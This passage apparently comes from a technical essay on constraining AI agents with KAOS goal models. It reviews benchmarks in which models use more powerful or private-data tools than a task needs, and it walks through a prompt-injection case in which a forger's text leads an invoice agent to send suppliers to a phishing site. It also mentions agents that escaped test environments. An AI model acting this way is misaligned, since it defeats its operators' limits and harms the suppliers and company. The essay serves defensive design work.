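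Would it help to tell the agent how powerful each tool is? Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October. The team includes the authors of elastic least privilege, and this is part of the experiment they had proposed, without the enforced budget. They added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10", or an instruction to use the least privilege, or both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, show why the choice of measure matters:

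| Added to the prompt | Powerful tool before trying every weaker one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished using only weaker tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the benchmark's official rate (first column of figures), but mostly because the model tried all three weaker tools before turning to a powerful one. The powerful tool was still unnecessary, because each weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt. Labels with irrelevant information, such as typical response times, didn't reduce the rate for any model. Labels and the instruction together worked best for most models.

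The official rate can therefore make a model look more restrained than it is. Kimi K2.5, with no labels or instruction, had an official rate of 18.0% but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in 7.9% of scenarios but finished 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each weaker tool once and then reported the failure. For a payment agent, stopping too early is the better mistake because the report alerts someone to the problem.

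### Written limits and vague requests

Many agents get "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task that include what the agent may and may not do. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether ten models respect these skills. In the first part, the models had to pick the narrowest sufficient skill from a set of 20 for each of 600 requests, and they failed on 35.5–52.7% of the requests. In the second part, with 1,543 requests, the models received the right skill, with its limits in plain language, and had to pick tools. The failure rates were 45.2–66.6% and rose to 75.0–97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient.

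Under the second part's strict definition of failure, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as excess privilege, even if it is no more powerful than the others, so the figures probably overstate the danger. They still support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models treat written limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents read private data unnecessarily. For instance, a banking agent asked for a balance may also look up the customer's transactions and card details. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. All seven models called more tools than necessary on average. They called almost exactly the tools they needed when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many when requests were vague.

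Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they present as an interpretation rather than an established mechanism. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a necessary call and c⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary one. It then pays to make a call whenever the probability that it is necessary exceeds

τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If a model behaves as though omitting a necessary call were nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold τ is 0.1, and the model calls every tool with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. When a request is vague, many tools exceed that threshold.

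"Unnecessary" here means that the user's literal words didn't require the call. People who reviewed 340 of the unnecessary calls judged 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. For vague requests, 15.6% were judged wanted, so some of the unnecessary calls were helpful guesses.

When the prompt listed exactly the permitted tools, the models stopped using excess tools and still called 95% of the tools they needed. A bare list of tool names may be easier to follow than the prose in a skill. But when the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, so each extra tool on a nearly minimal list reduces the benefit.

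On the less precise requests, asking models to justify each planned call raised the number of calls from 2.28 to 2.42 times the minimum, while asking them to remove unjustified calls cut it to 1.74 times. Each permission in a goal model also has a reason, but someone other than the agent should check the reasons and delete any permission that isn't justified.

None of these benchmarks used real services or gave models goals in KAOS form. They measure how readily a model uses access its task doesn't require, but provide little evidence of how often it would pay the wrong invoice. The rates also vary so much between models that a company should test the one it uses.

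### Misusing access the agent needs

Defenders of goal models can reply that these results are the best argument for deriving access carefully, because agents that don't restrain themselves need external limits.

This reply is right about surplus access, but an agent can also do harm with access it needs. Suppose a forger writes to the company in a supplier's name. The manager puts the invoice on hold and pastes part of the letter into the reason for the hold, which is marked as shareable. The pasted text includes an instruction to ask the supplier to confirm its bank details on a certain website. The agent follows the instruction and sends the notice to the correct contact from the company's real address, so the supplier has good reason to trust it. Every permission the agent used was on the minimal list.

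The company can prevent this by narrowing the tool further. If the notice is a fixed template and the reason comes from a short list of codes, the agent can't pass on the forger's words. At worst, it sends the wrong code or no notice.

That doesn't work when the job is to write something new. The vendor research agent has to write its own messages to suppliers, and a coding assistant has to edit the program. A harmful edit to the right file uses the same permission as a good one, so an ordinary access check allows both. The company then needs tests, a second reviewer or a person who reads the result before it takes effect.

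In the PRISM trial, narrower roles prevented most of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded, and the few that remained could use only tools that the roles still allowed. An attacker who can choose among many injection texts may need only one that works.

### Attaching limits on autonomy to obstacles

A proposal from September 2026 tries to decide in advance when an agent should stop acting alone. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, start from a KAOS model with its obstacles and add two signals. Surprise is a yes/no flag for an event that matches no outcome in the model. Regret is meant to capture how much better another available action would have been. The regret index is

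DRI = min(1, P × S / T).

- P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each prompt the agent sends the user.
- S combines how slowly the user responds, how often they refuse and how often they give up.
- T is a "trust buffer", which starts at 1 and shrinks as regret accumulates.

The agent continues while the index is below 0.6, with some caution if the surprise flag is set. From 0.6, it must take protective measures such as interrupting the job, and above a second threshold a person takes over. In the paper's example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medicine, and the resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5, which gives S = 1.58. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, and 0.56 after five, with T at 0.6. A sixth would raise it to about 0.65 even if T stayed the same, and the agent would have to change its approach.

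The main results come from a simulation with invented logs and no language model. With the full mechanism, none of the 100 runs ended in a "silent failure", compared with 96% under a rule that reacted only to surprise. But the sensor behind the surprise signal was frozen, so that rule had almost nothing to react to. The simulation shows that the second signal can work when the surprise signal is missing, as Almohammadi and colleagues designed it to do.

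A separate test used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to carry out harmful tasks. Almohammadi and colleagues applied their rule to recorded results from seven models on 208 scenarios. The refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. For the other five models, the rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Even the two improvements are weak evidence. The Claude test replaced the user's response time with a severity score for the type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 6 for fraud, but real tasks don't come with such a label. The paper is inconsistent about how it graded GPT-OSS-120B. For the five models that didn't improve, a program searched chat replies for refusal phrases and counted "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance, so their true refusal rates may be higher. Because every scenario was harmful,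 this test can't show how many legitimate jobs the rule would stop.

Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that their rule strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't replace it. On this evidence, the rule would help least with the least reliable agents. The index is also a poor fit for the invoice job, because an agent can quietly pay a forger without annoying anyone.

Setting a limit for a particular obstacle before deployment is still useful if the signal that triggers it suits the job. For example, if the bank refuses two payments in one run, pay_invoice could stop accepting calls and pass the remaining invoices to the clerk. The signal then comes from the bank, and ordinary software enforces the limit.

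### Treating the AI agent as part of the surroundings

KAOS already has a place for agents that the software can't control. In van Lamsweerde's 2007 overview, an argument that a system meets a goal G has the form

R, E, D ⊢ G.

R stands for the requirements on the new software, E for the expectations about the people and devices around it, and D for the domain properties. The company would normally put the AI agent's goals in R, because the agent is software. If the company can't guarantee the agent's behaviour, it should put those goals in E, with its expectations of the manager and the clerk.

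It can then delete every expectation about the AI agent and see which goals still follow. For the invoice job, with the wrappers in place:

| Goal | Still follows? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| no wrong invoice gets paid | yes | pay_invoice rejects it |
| each order matches its invoice | yes | pay_invoice fills in the account and amount |
| no supplier learns a private reason | yes, if the manager marks reasons correctly | the agent never sees private ones |
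| payment ordered within a day | no | the agent may do nothing |
| supplier notified within a day | no | the agent may do nothing |

The last two goals can still be met if a scheduled program lists unpaid invoices and missing notices on Friday afternoon and the clerk deals with them. This is agent substitution, and it takes some of the clerk's time whenever the agent fails.

Obstacle analysis also becomes simpler for Avoid goals. Van Lamsweerde's overview requires, as a third condition in the definition of an obstacle, that the surroundings of the responsible agents can cause it. Once the AI agent is part of those surroundings, its mistakes meet this condition. The analyst doesn't have to predict why the agent might misbehave, and can assume that it may make any call its tools accept, in any order.

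An analyst should question the domain properties too. Companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them, so "the agent can reach only the test machines" was an assumption that the agent could break. The analyst should treat such a statement as a goal for the software that contains the agent, and look for obstacles to that goal.

The rules for refinement and access still apply after this change. Even a better model can't realize a goal that is unrealizable with its interface, so the theorem still rules out bad assignments. The derived list still shows which access serves no goal. But the conclusion of any proof that relies on the AI agent to act becomes an estimate. If the agent orders 99% of payments on time and 98.5% of ordered payments arrive on time, about 97.5% of suppliers are paid as planned, provided the two kinds of failure are independent.

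For vendor research, fewer goals pass the deletion test. The goal of making no payments and signing no contracts passes if the agent's tools can't do either. The goal of comparing vendors fairly doesn't pass, so the head of purchasing has to check some of the vendors before relying on the agent's table.
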